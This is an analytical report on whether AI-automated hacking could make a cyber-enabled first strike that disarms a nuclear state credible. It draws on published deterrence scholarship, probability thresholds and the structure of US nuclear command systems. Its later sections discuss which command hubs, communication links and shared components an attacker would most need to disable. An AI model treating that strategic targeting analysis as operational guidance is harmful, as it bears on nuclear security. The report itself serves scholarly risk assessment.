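# Whether AI-automated hacking makes a cyber-enabled disarming strike on nuclear forces credible

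## What it would mean to disarm a nuclear state through its networks

A disarming strike is a first strike that aims to leave a nuclear-armed state unable to retaliate with unacceptable damage. Strategists also call it a counterforce first strike because it targets the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. In a cyber-enabled version, the attacker would also break into the networks that carry warnings to the enemy's leaders and orders to its missiles, bombers and submarines, in order to delay, weaken or prevent retaliation. The idea is decades old, but artificial intelligence (AI) can now search software for flaws, write code to exploit them and run intrusions in many networks at once, work that used to depend on a small number of skilled people.

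### Why a first strike is normally suicidal

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an adversary from some act, including a nuclear attack, by threatening nuclear punishment. It depends less on how many warheads a state owns than on how many it could still fire after a nuclear attack. This ability to retaliate is called second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained this in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Lalwani said that as long as two nuclear powers can each do unacceptable damage in reply, "a first strike would be suicidal".

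By Winter-Levy's figure, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a strike that destroyed everything except one submarine would still have failed. States build their forces so that some weapons should survive an attack. The United States spreads its weapons among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China keep some of their missiles on trucks that move between hiding places.

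Two rivals that both have a secure second strike are in a state of mutual assured destruction. Geist and Lohn (2018), in their RAND Corporation study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, describe this as a condition rather than a strategy, and one that both superpowers hoped to escape. Ronald Reagan wanted a missile defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and the Soviet Union built an elaborate civil defence programme. A state that escaped would gain a large advantage. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that a successful counterforce first strike could start and finish a great-power war within hours. First-strike stability normally keeps states from attempting such a strike. Geist and Lohn define it as the situation in which no state can launch a surprise attack without significant fear of devastating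 retaliation.

### Three ways to take retaliation away

Lalwani and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could undermine a rival's second strike by destroying its weapons, disabling its command system, or intercepting what it launches.

A "splendid first strike" destroys an enemy's whole nuclear arsenal before it can fire. The attacker must find every submarine and mobile launcher and hit them all at nearly the same time. Nuclear submarines are hard to find because seawater is almost opaque to radar and they run so quietly that they sometimes collide with one another underwater. To intercept missiles after launch, the attacker's defences would have to track perhaps hundreds of them, moving at twenty times the speed of sound, and destroy them in under half an hour, while the other side adds decoys that cost much less than interceptors.

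Disabling the command system differs from the other two routes because the weapons may survive intact. They stay in their silos and submarines because no warning reached the leaders, or no valid order reached the crews. Hacking is most directly useful here, and Winter-Levy called the cyber domain both the biggest uncertainty and the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems. Success on one of the three routes can also make another easier. Intruders might learn where submarines are from the networks that track and communicate with them, and even delaying the rival's response would give the attacker more time to hunt for launchers.

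### From warning to order

A nuclear command system, which the military calls NC3 for nuclear command, control and communications, is more than a computer network. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) gives the official US definition, which covers facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. According to Lalwani, American NC3 comprises more than 150 separate systems. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, notes that the US Air Force alone owns over 100, and that many conventional networks feed into NC3 without formally belonging to it.

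In an attack, infrared satellites would generally detect the heat of a missile launch first, and ground radars would then look for the missiles. Command centres would combine these reports with other intelligence and send an assessment to the national leaders, who would consult and decide. The leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate, or only minutes if they mean to launch on warning. Their order would then travel by several channels to crews on land, in the air and under the sea, who must check that it is genuine before acting on it and who send back reports on their own condition. Slower work, such as maintaining the forces and revising the war plans, goes on every day.

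A nuclear command system has to meet two conflicting demands, traditionally called "always-never" (Lindsay, 2019, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*). The weapons must always be ready when a legitimate authority orders their use, and must never be usable by accident or by anyone else. Keeping weapons on a hair trigger makes them more ready but raises the risk of accidental or unauthorized use, while heavy safeguards do the reverse. Someone planning a disarming strike wants to stop the weapons from being ready when ordered, but a clumsy intrusion might instead set off the launch it was supposed to prevent.

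### Flaws, footholds and effects

The rest of this report uses five terms from computer security, which can be explained with the example of a hotel that has electronic door locks. A mistake in the lock software that lets a wrongly coded card open a door is a vulnerability, and it is a zero-day as long as the hotel does not know about it. A card coded to use the mistake is an exploit. A thief who uses that card to get into the back office and stays there unnoticed has access, which lasts until he uses it, the staff find him or the hotel changes the locks. The cyber effect is what he then does to the hotel's operations, such as delaying the night porter's messages, blocking them or sending a false reading to the fire-alarm panel.

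A software flaw does not by itself give an attacker control of a system. Most software has flaws for which nobody has written an exploit, an exploit is useless on a machine the attacker cannot reach, and access to one part of a network may not give control over the part the attacker needs.

The National Research Council's *On the Nature of Cybersecurity* (2014) distinguishes cyber exploitation (stealing information) from cyberattack (disrupting or damaging systems) and notes that both generally use the same basic techniques to get in. A state that finds an intruder in its command system may therefore be unable to tell whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage.

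The Council also describes a perfectly secure computer, sealed in a metal box so that no information can pass in or out. Nobody can hack it, but it is useless. A nuclear command system cannot be isolated this way because it must receive warnings and send orders. But the Council adds that hackers' often-cited advantage, that they need to succeed only once while the defender must succeed every time, holds mainly when they can choose the moment. An intruder on a timetable does not have unlimited tries, and few operations would have a stricter timetable than a disarming strike.

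### From *WarGames* to "Thermonuclear Cyberwar"

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager hacks into the North American air defence command and almost starts a third world war. Reagan saw it and reportedly asked his staff whether such a thing was possible. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs later replied, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." Reagan ordered reviews that led to a classified directive on the security of government telecommunications and computers.

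The story comes from *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016), which also shows that the military had its own reasons to worry. In 1979 a Strategic Air Command task group described American warning and communications systems as "fragile". Loose circuits, faulty computer parts and a training tape loaded into a live system by mistake had all produced false signs of attack. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that if such things can happen by accident, one has to assume that someone could, at least in principle, cause them on purpose. But they add that operators caught the errors, and that a real attacker would face formidable problems of intelligence and planning.

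The closest thing to a precedent that Gartzke and Lindsay offer is Canopy Wing, a secret American programme known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, allegedly from a source in NATO. It reportedly included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack, precision strikes on command bunkers, and computer-simulated voices giving false orders to aircraft and submarines. The details remain sketchy, but Gartzke and Lindsay reasonably infer that nobody would seriously plan to disable a command system without also striking the weapons. The adversary would eventually recover from the disruption, and by then it would expect the worst.

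Both authors are sceptical about cyberwar in general and think hacking mostly makes strong states slightly stronger. They make an exception for nuclear crises because of the role information plays in them.

States can show off nuclear weapons without losing much, because knowing about a missile does little to stop it, and one that gets through can destroy a capital. The Soviet Union was secretive about almost everything, yet it paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases. Each side could therefore form a fair idea of how much damage a war would do. This was a large part of what kept the peace, according to the theory of war that Gartzke and Lindsay use, in which states tend to fight when they disagree about how the fight would go.

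A cyber attacker, by contrast, shows the defender what to repair if it proves that it is inside a network, and is hard to tell from a bluffer if it only hints at it. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. Their example is Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched against it within weeks of its discovery.

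A crisis could end in war, even if neither leader is reckless or confused, when one state has secretly disabled part of its rival's command system. That state knows the balance has shifted in its favour and sees no need to back down, but it cannot say why without losing the advantage. The rival believes its deterrent is intact, so it also stands firm and raises the stakes further than it would if it knew the truth.

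The outcome depends on what the target finds out. Gartzke and Lindsay work through the cases, including the ones in which it "detects" an intrusion that never took place:

| What the target believes | Its command system is sound | Its command system is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | Stable deterrence | High risk of war |
| There is an intrusion it cannot remove | The rival can bluff, or the target feels pressure to use its weapons before it loses them | The rival can coerce, or the target feels the same pressure |
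| There was an intrusion and it is gone | Spiral of mistrust | Spiral of mistrust |

This argument is deductive, and Gartzke and Lindsay had no access to classified facts about any command system. They model an ideal operation that works, stays hidden, and fails immediately if discovered. They grant that real operations may be harder to dislodge, and that a state which learns it has been hacked might prefer to settle. Evidence still lags behind the theory. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later article that looks for the answer in the structure of networks, calls current understanding of when and why cyber operations cause nuclear instability "inchoate at best". Still, the argument establishes, without assuming panic or error, that a hidden capability and a deterrent that works by being seen are a bad combination.

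### Two meanings of "credible"

Denis Healey, a British defence minister whom Geist and Lohn quote, said that American retaliation had to be only five per cent credible to deter the Russians but ninety-five per cent credible to reassure the Europeans. How credible a capability needs to be therefore depends on the audience. Asking whether AI makes a cyber-enabled disarming strike "credible" raises the same problem, because the word covers two questions.

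To rationally rely on a cyber-enabled disarming strike, an attacker would need good grounds to think that the cyber effects would arrive on time and last long enough, and that the surviving weapons could not do unacceptable damage. Lalwani asked listeners of the 80,000 Hours podcast to imagine telling a president that an AI system knows, with 100% certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons are. Would the president believe it firmly enough to act, when nobody can test the capability in advance? A claim to have silenced China's command system would raise the same doubts.

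The other question is whether a target would believe that its rival might have such a capability, which requires far less. The target only has to find that it cannot rule the capability out, and a clean security check settles little because a good intruder leaves no trace. Gartzke and Lindsay write that nuclear powers must imagine that their systems may have been compromised "whether they have or not". They also expect states whose systems really are compromised to underestimate the problem, so a state's fear need not match its exposure. Geist and Lohn reached a similar view from workshops with nuclear and AI experts in 2017, concluding that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can do. Their example was a system for tracking missile launchers, which "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". Their conclusion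 rests on expert judgement rather than observation of any crisis, but it applies easily to hacking, where outsiders can see even less of what a rival has.

So the two answers can differ in either direction. A target might fear a capability that no sensible attacker would risk its cities on, or an attacker might really have a capability that the target doesn't suspect, which is the case that worried Gartzke and Lindsay most. New technologies often pass through a period of hype, when people overestimate their effectiveness, and later through a "trust gap", when people underestimate it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* applies this pattern to AI in the nuclear domain.

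An attacker can also overestimate what its cyber attack would achieve. Lindsay lists such overconfidence among the ways a crisis could turn nuclear, though he thinks that a surprise disarming attack in peacetime "strains credibility". He also describes a case in which neither side plans a disarming strike. A state breaks into a rival's command system only for reconnaissance, perhaps even to reassure itself that the rival's deterrent works. The rival finds the intruder, cannot tell reconnaissance from preparation for an attack, and assumes an attack is being prepared. During a crisis, the rival's leaders may then consider launching on warning because they fear a disarming strike that the other side neither intends nor is able to carry out.

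## How sure an attacker would have to be

Suppose advisers tell a leader that a plan combining hacking with missiles has a 90% chance of disarming a rival. Whether the plan is worth the risk depends on how bad failure would be and on what the leader expects to happen if he does nothing. A crisis changes that expectation a great deal, so a plan that would normally look mad may then look tempting. The numbers in the examples below are only illustrations, since nobody has measured these quantities for any real pair of states.

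### The bar in peacetime

Call P the probability that the whole strike works, so that the rival cannot retaliate with unacceptable damage. Success brings the attacker a gain B and failure brings a loss C, both compared with leaving things as they are. The strike pays on average only if P × B is greater than (1 − P) × C, or, after rearranging, if

P > C / (B + C)

If the loss from failure (C) would be no larger than the gain from success (B), any probability of success (P) above 0.5 would be enough. If C is 99 times B, P has to exceed 0.99. The figure of 99 is arbitrary, but the required P isn't very sensitive to it. An attacker who thinks C is only 20 times B still needs a P above 0.95.

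Winter-Levy set much the same standard informally, telling 80,000 Hours that the attacker has to get close to 100% certainty. He added that a state may decline to strike even when it could get away with it. The United States had nuclear weapons several years before the Soviet Union did, but its leaders did not use that advantage, partly because they thought the public would not tolerate a preemptive attack and partly because they did not want to start another war. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a formal model of crises between nuclear states, likewise assumes that two states may fight a conventional war over something valuable, but that neither would deliberately launch a nuclear first strike over it unless its existence was at stake.

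### How a crisis lowers the bar

Waiting is unsafe if the rival might strike first. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) compares this to a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

A leader in that position compares two bad outcomes. Let q be the probability that the rival will strike first if the leader waits, and Lf the loss from that full attack. Let Lr be the loss from partial retaliation, which is what the rival's surviving weapons would do after the leader's own strike had failed. Striking looks better than waiting when

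(1 − P) × Lr < q × Lf

Suppose that partial retaliation would do 30% as much damage as a full attack. P must exceed 0.83 if the leader sees a 5% chance that the rival will strike first, but only 0.33 if he sees a 20% chance. The table also includes a more pessimistic case, in which even partial retaliation would do 90% of the damage.

| Chance that the rival strikes first | P needed if retaliation does 30% of the damage | P needed if retaliation does 90% of the damage |
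|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 30% | Any chance at all | 0.67 |

A hacking capability that raised P from 0.3 to 0.4 would not change a peacetime decision. If the chance of being attacked were 20% and retaliation would do 30% of full damage, the capability would make the leader prefer to strike. If the chance of attack were 30%, it would again make no difference, because the leader would prefer to strike even without it.

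Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, used the same comparison in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) to ask how likely an enemy attack would have to seem before striking looked better than waiting. He called this probability the critical risk. In the notation used here, it is (1 − P) × Lr / Lf. If retaliation would do 30% of full damage, an attacker with an even chance of success has a critical risk of 15%, and one with a 90% chance has a critical risk of 3%. Ellsberg worried that when the critical risk is low, a strike can look like a rational response to the very ambiguous signs of attack that any warning system produces from time to time.

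Ellsberg's main example was a plan to put American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The missiles would have been useful in a first strike, but a surprise attack would have destroyed most of them, so they would have been little use for retaliation. He calculated that they would lower the critical risk on both sides. A hidden foothold in a rival's command system is similar because it is most useful to whoever moves first and may be useless once the rival finds it.

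Schelling worked out when such a capability harms its owner. He valued peace at 1 and both sides attacking at 0, and assumed that each side has some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. A successful surprise attack is worth h, and an attempt at one achieves surprise with probability Q. Each side prefers peace as long as the other's chance of such an irrational or mistaken attack is below 1 − Q × h. If h is 1.2 and that chance is 20%, Q must stay below 0.67. Above that level, the side with the capability prefers to attack and the other side knows it, so both attack and each gets 0. Schelling concluded that a state in this position should visibly reduce its own ability to achieve surprise, or even pay to improve its enemy's alert system.

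### What the simple version leaves out

The crisis inequality assumes that a successful strike does the attacker no harm. According to Pimpale, planners expected the fallout from even a perfect counterforce strike to kill tens of millions of people in the target country, though he thinks that more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could cut the toll to tens of thousands. If those deaths are counted along with the radiation that drifts back, the collapse of trade and the reaction of every other nuclear state, success might do the attacker, say, 5% as much harm as a full attack on it would. With a 5% chance that the rival strikes first, no strike could then look better than waiting, because even certain success would do the attacker as much harm as waiting does on average. With a 20% chance, the required P rises only from 0.33 to 0.40.

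Another assumption has the opposite effect, raising the required P. The inequality assumes that waiting brings no losses if the rival does not strike, but Ellsberg noted that it can, such as defeat in a limited war, the loss of allies or an uprising at home. If the leader expects such losses to equal 5% of those from a full attack, and sees a 5% chance that the rival strikes first, the required P falls from 0.83 to about 0.68.

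The inequality also assumes that a strike which fails to disarm the rival still reduces the retaliation. That may not be true if the rival launches on warning, because most of its missiles would leave before the attacker's warheads landed. The inequality also treats q as fixed, although a leader can often lower it by talking, offering a concession or standing some forces down.

In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) describes the general worry that, if going first has an advantage and war seems likely enough, a preemptive strike may seem "the least of evils" even though it cannot prevent terrible retaliation. But he also constructed games that are completely stable despite first-strike advantages, and argued that these advantages are only one of several interacting factors. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) likewise separates crises by how strong the incentives are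 to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. An attacker would therefore need less certainty specifically in crises where leaders think that war may come whatever they do.

Even in that kind of crisis, a leader would struggle to say how sure he would have to be. Raising q, the chance of attack, from 5% to 20% lowers the required P from 0.83 to 0.33, and it is hard to see how any intelligence service could reliably tell those two chances apart. A frightened leader could convince himself of the higher figure without any new evidence.

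### Four channels and one shared flaw

P is the probability that every part of the attack works, and an attack on a command system would have several parts. Suppose the rival can send a launch order over four channels and the attacker has to cut all of them. If the attacker has a 90% chance of cutting each one, and the attempts are independent (success on one doesn't change the odds on the others), its chance of cutting all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. With ten channels, it would be about 35%. To have a 99% chance of cutting all four, the attacker would need about a 99.75% chance on each.

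Now suppose that all four channels depend on the same piece of software, and that the attacker has found a flaw in it. Exploiting the flaw has a 0.7 probability of disabling all four at once. If that fails, the attacker can still try to cut the channels separately. The attacker's overall chance of success is now 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.66), or about 90%. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when supposedly separate systems fail together because of something they share.

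Finding more ordinary flaws might help much less. If the attacker found enough ways into one channel to be certain of cutting it, its overall chance would rise only from 66% to 73%, because it would still have to cut the other three. Spare methods are more useful when they cover every channel. A second, independent 90% method for each of the four would raise the total to 96%, which is higher than with the shared flaw. But the attacker would then need eight working methods across four heavily guarded systems, and a defender who found one would probably start looking for the rest. We therefore can't infer much about P from the number of flaws an AI system has found unless we also know where they are and what the channels have in common.

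A shared point of failure does not have to be software. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) notes that in the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch, which creates a single point of potential failure. Goldstein and Salib still think it far from obvious that even very advanced AI could disarm a nuclear arsenal, partly because the weapons are not networked. Governments also try to prevent shared failures. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that they invest heavily in separate systems that run on different frequencies and software, and that some of these systems may not be digital at all. An attacker would need to know whether these systems are actually separate or rely on the same supplier, component or update.

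An attacker's separate strikes can also fail for the same reason. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) reports that the American-led coalition made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles during the 1991 Gulf War, and that no evidence shows it destroyed a single mobile launcher. If each strike had independently had even a 1% chance of destroying a launcher, the coalition could have expected to destroy about 15. Repeating the attack did not help much because the Iraqis had hidden the launchers well, which hindered every strike.

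In a cyber operation, the shared weakness might be the need for secrecy, or a mistaken picture of the rival's network that every test relied on. If the plan has a 90% chance of staying secret until the attack and is useless otherwise, the attacker's 90% chance of cutting the four channels falls to about 81%, just under the 83% it needed in the milder crisis.

An attacker would have to do more than silence the command system. Pimpale lists six things it must achieve together: suppress launch on warning; destroy the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos; stop any missiles that survive; and overcome the taboo on nuclear use. The taboo is not a technical task. If the attacker had a 95% chance of success at each of the other five, and those chances were independent, it would succeed at all five only 77% of the time. This somewhat understates the attacker's chances, because good missile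 defences would let it miss a few weapons.

Multiplying probabilities also works better for machines than for nuclear crises. Martin Hellman, who has applied engineers' risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, points out that a power station's cooling pump either works or has failed, whereas crises vary in degree and depend heavily on human behaviour. The same difficulty applies to cutting a channel, since orders might arrive late or garbled and crews might find another way to check them. Hellman still thinks crude estimates are useful, even if they are right only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Estimates that rough may be enough to distinguish a safe policy from a reckless one, but a leader could not use them to determine whether P is 0.83 or 0.99.

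### How many surviving weapons are too many

How sure an attacker would have to be depends on what counts as failure, which strategists disagree about. Winter-Levy described two camps. Most academics hold that unless an attacker can be very confident of destroying every weapon, the number it destroys hardly matters, because a strike that removed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would still leave enough to devastate the United States. The other camp, whose view has long been US government policy, favours "damage limitation". It sees an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and thinks that the ability to limit damage makes American threats more believable.

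The two camps are in effect using different columns of the table. Even at an estimated 20% chance that the rival will strike first, someone who thinks partial retaliation would be nearly as bad as a full attack needs a P of 0.78, while someone who thinks it would be much less bad needs only 0.33. Better intelligence about the rival's network would not settle this disagreement because, as Winter-Levy said, what a country would find unbearable is a political question rather than a technological one.

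McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, was in the first camp. Wu quotes him saying that safety from thermonuclear weapons requires "a kill rate very near 100 per cent". The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons* reports that he said the destruction of just one city would be unthinkably horrifying and called analysts who set acceptable losses in lives "inhuman". By this standard, Winter-Levy's single surviving submarine would be far more than enough to deter an attack.

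Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND strategist, had disputed this way of thinking in the 1950s. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* he addressed the claim that ten hydrogen bombs are enough to deter anyone, which assumes that the bombs will reach their targets. He argued that bombers at ten separate bases would be unlikely to survive a large attack and get through, and that modest civil defences might keep the damage from any that did within tolerable limits. His argument is weaker for submarines at sea, because an attacker must first find them. But a modern version of it applies to any weapon that survives but never receives a launch order, since that weapon won't reach its target either.

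China is the best historical test of how much uncertainty is needed to deter a first strike, because for decades such a strike might well have destroyed its small nuclear force. Wu, of Renmin University in Beijing, asked "how uncertain is enough?" instead of the Cold War question "how much is enough?", and looked for the moment when China's rivals began to believe that it could retaliate.

In 1969, when the Soviet Union threatened China with nuclear attack, China had two suitable bombers and a few medium-range missiles. A former Soviet intelligence officer later recalled that Moscow did not fear them. The Soviets still held back, apparently because they expected a large strike to start a world war and a small one to lead to endless guerrilla fighting. In 1971 Henry Kissinger said that the United States had some ability to disarm China. By 1974 American intelligence judged that China had a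 modest but credible ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union. Wu finds signs of a similar change on the Soviet side.

The arrival of a mobile missile called the DF-3 had changed the situation. China had only about 25 of them, and each needed several service trucks and four hours of preparation. Few Chinese missile regiments could launch anything without help from outside technicians, and according to Wu, China itself did not become confident in its deterrent until about 1984. Foreign governments could not see these problems, and Wu thinks they probably assumed that any missile in the field would work. A leader who made the same assumption would still count a missile unit as a threat even after his hackers told him that they had cut it off.

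In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) later modelled attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in each case, and concluded that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* similarly calls the vulnerability China accepted "striking". The record suggests that a fairly small chance of retaliation has been enough to discourage an attack. But it covers only one country, and mostly shows what officials believed about China's missiles. We do not know of any American or Soviet leader who rejected a promising plan to disarm China because a few missiles might survive.

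### Leaders are not calculators

Ellsberg called his framework "a machine for asking useful questions" and did not think leaders decide by working out inequalities. He listed reasons why a state might attack even when its calculations favored waiting. Its rival might have misjudged the state's aims, the state's circumstances might change suddenly, or someone might act on impulse or without authority. He also complained that policymakers tend to reject such frameworks as too simple and then decide using cruder ones that they never write down.

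Scholars have raised related objections since at least the 1970s, when researchers began testing deterrence theory against evidence and questioning its assumption that leaders are rational (Lonergan 2025, *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*). Lonergan stresses that a threat works only through the adversary's perception of it, which varies with national strategic culture and individual psychology. She adds that it is also uncertain how fast military AI will develop and what armed forces will use it for.

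People often avoid very uncertain options, which would make a cyber-enabled strike less attractive than its P suggests. Ben-Haim, who developed a way of comparing options without assigning probabilities, argues that a planner may reject the option that looks better if it is also much more uncertain. Hackers might put their chance of success at 90% but admit that it could be as low as 50%, since they have never tried the plan on the real network. A leader guarding against the worst case would judge the plan by the 50% figure. In peacetime this caution favours doing nothing, because leaders know what an ordinary year without a nuclear war looks like. It is much less likely to prevent a strike in a crisis, when the leader is just as unsure what will happen if he waits.

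## What a cyber attack would have to disable

The four channels in the worked example represent a far larger system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 individual systems in American nuclear command, while Lalwani gives a figure of more than 150. The two counts probably include different things. An attacker would have to break every route by which the rival could still retaliate with unacceptable damage, though this would not require disabling every system. Those routes depend on whether the rival launches on warning or absorbs the attack first. The American system is the easiest to examine because the United States publishes more about it than other nuclear states do about theirs.

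### From the sensors to the submarines

*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) places the American radars that check the warning satellites' reports in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warning system draws on two independent sources that use different physics, a practice called dual phenomenology. An attacker who disabled only the satellites would therefore delay the warning rather than prevent it. Disabling the radars too might stop the United States from launching on warning, leaving its land-based missiles in their silos when the strike arrived.

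That would not affect the submarines at sea. The attack also would not stay hidden for long, because the same warning system takes in data from sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Suddenly losing warning data during a crisis would also be alarming, and American defence officials have said that an attack on these assets would be highly escalatory.

The centres that combine the sensors' reports are more tempting targets because each handles so many of them. If a centre failed, leaders would have scattered reports and nobody to reconcile them. If an intruder falsified its output, they might have a false but convincing picture. Resolving either problem could take up much of the half hour or less that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. But a president who had already concluded that an attack was under way could still order retaliation.

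The order would go out through a command post. The main ones on the ground are the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and the Global Operations Center in Omaha, which sends launch messages to silos, bombers and submarines. Four converted Boeing 747s can take over if an enemy destroys the ground centres. The loss of one post would delay the order. Disabling all of them is about as close as hacking alone could come to disarming a state, because the surviving forces would have no valid order, only whatever fallback procedures their crews have.

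An attacker could get the same result by breaking the communications, but would have to break nearly all of them, because a crew needs only one authentic message. Cortino and Murphy describe a mixture of secure phone lines, undersea cables, aircraft and satellites, some government-owned and some commercial. Cold War engineers also put a transmitter on a missile so that it could broadcast launch codes from above if leaders had no other way to send them. Experts still often question how much of the network would survive a real war.

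The remaining possibility is to sabotage the weapons. A missile that will not launch, or that flies off course, is useless however good the communications are. The attacker would have to sabotage the Minuteman missiles in silos, the Trident missiles on submarines, and the bombers with their bombs and cruise missiles, since any one of these three groups could do unacceptable damage by itself.

Much of the rest, such as planning, training and maintenance, could fail without preventing retaliation. Lindsay lists unreliable equipment and delays in readiness as the likely results of hacking the industrial side of the nuclear enterprise. These would be expensive and might shrink the force over the years, but they would not stop a missile already on alert.

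### Hubs, links and certainty

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks that most writing on hacking and nuclear war overlooks how the parts of a nuclear force are connected. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* she treats the force as a network of nodes (sensors, command centres, weapons) joined by links. A node with many links is a hub. If twelve radar stations all report to one centre, an attacker can cut off all twelve by disabling that centre. If every station can report to any of four centres, the attacker has to disable all four or cut 48 links.

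She takes the principle from percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks fall apart as they lose nodes. A network of many small nodes with several paths between them can lose a great many nodes before it stops working, while a network with a few large hubs and few paths can collapse after losing a handful. She gives the internet as an example of the first kind, since it can survive the random removal of an extraordinary number of nodes. But hackers choose their targets, and a network that survives random losses may still have a few nodes worth attacking.

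States have good reasons to build hubs anyway. Central control is fast and efficient, and makes it harder for a rogue officer to launch a weapon. A dense network is better for collaboration than for guarding the authority to use nuclear weapons. A state could in principle build a network that combines resilience, efficiency and control, but it would be complicated and expensive.

Schneider then adds entanglement, the use of the same sensors, networks or weapons for nuclear and conventional missions. She distinguishes three ways in which nuclear use could come about. Deliberate use is a choice made for advantage. Inadvertent use grows out of a conventional war, for instance when one side mistakes an attack on a shared radar for the start of a nuclear strike. In accidental use nobody has decided to use a nuclear weapon at all. Combining these gives her table:

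| | Few large hubs, limited paths | Many small nodes, multiple paths |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems entangled | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| Nuclear and conventional systems separate | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient to cyber attack, but least efficient and most expensive |

The combination of separate systems and few hubs matters most for a disarming strike. She argues that an attacker facing a few hubs can be more confident that the attack's effects will spread through the network and last. If the nuclear network is also separate from the conventional one, the attacker knows which of the two it has broken into. A planner could therefore most justifiably claim a high P for this kind of network.

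Duplicate nodes and spare paths take that confidence away, which makes a deliberate strike less attractive. But the added complexity also makes it harder for the owner to know how vulnerable the network is, and the owner may become complacent or anxious. If nuclear and conventional forces share hubs, an enemy fighting a limited war has an ordinary military reason to attack them, and the owner may read the attack as an attempt to disarm it. If the shared network is dense, no single node is as valuable a target, and the danger comes from the network's complexity, because an intrusion might have effects that neither side foresaw.

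Separating nuclear from conventional systems is an obvious way to avoid misunderstandings in a conventional war, but according to Schneider's argument, it gives the enemy a cleaner target unless the state also adds spare nodes.

The American system spans more than one cell of the table. Its intelligence sensors used to be few and specialised, but are now many and shared, so an attacker would have to disable a large proportion of them to make much difference. This is less true of the satellites that watch for launches. Cortino and Murphy count six in the main infrared constellation, and the Space Force is only now moving towards larger numbers in lower orbits. Data from all these sensors increasingly flow into a few large processing centres, which Schneider regards as valuable and vulnerable. Since the Cold War, arms control, smaller budgets and rising costs have left states with fewer weapons,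 and so with fewer nodes to lose.

Command posts are scarce and have few links, most of them one-way. Schneider stresses that this design is a political choice that predates digital technology. Because losing these nodes could bring down the whole network, she rates them the most dangerous targets in terms of tempting an attacker into a deliberate first strike. She also rates them the hardest to penetrate, because an attacker would need either physical access to cables on the defender's territory or a position from which to intercept encrypted radio and satellite links.

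Overall, though, she doubts that hacking will have the "Armageddon effects" that many people fear, and she thinks intruders are more likely to cause trouble by tampering with data. Even small falsifications could lead operators to distrust everything on their screens, which might cause an accident if the forces were already on high alert. An attacker planning to disarm its rival would get little benefit from this, since confused operators may still be able to launch.

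The table lists hypotheses that nobody outside government can check against a wiring diagram. They are useful because they prompt an analyst to ask how many nodes an attacker must disable at once.

### Different machines and shared parts

A Minuteman silo, a Trident submarine and a bomber have different computers, software and ways of receiving messages, so code that works against one will usually do nothing to another. Even if two of them shared a flaw, the attacker would need a separate way into each. Schneider concludes that multiple platforms require multiple exploits and means of access, so the difficulty grows quickly with the variety of the force. Lindsay makes a similar point about reliability. Engineers can test or simulate a standard warhead design and then trust every copy, but almost every cyber operation involves custom engineering for a new target, so success against one target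 is weak evidence that an attack on the next will work.

The exception is anything that several platforms share. Schneider mentions satellite navigation and components such as semiconductors. A weapon that steers by its own instruments is less exposed to attacks on satellite navigation, but it is also less precise. She considers a hidden flaw inside many different weapons, the common-cause failure of the earlier example, the most dangerous attack on the weapons part of the force, because a state that had one might be confident enough to risk a first strike. It would also be among the most difficult attacks, since the attacker would have to infiltrate the supply chain years ahead without knowing which parts would end up where.

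Two legs of the American nuclear force also share an aircraft, the E-6B, which relays orders to submarines and can send launch commands to land-based missiles, though both legs have other channels. The Congressional Research Service reports that the E-6B's planned successor, the E-130J, will serve only the submarines, and that the Air Force has begun looking for another way to launch the missiles from the air. If it uses a separate aircraft, an attacker would have to disable two aircraft types instead of one.

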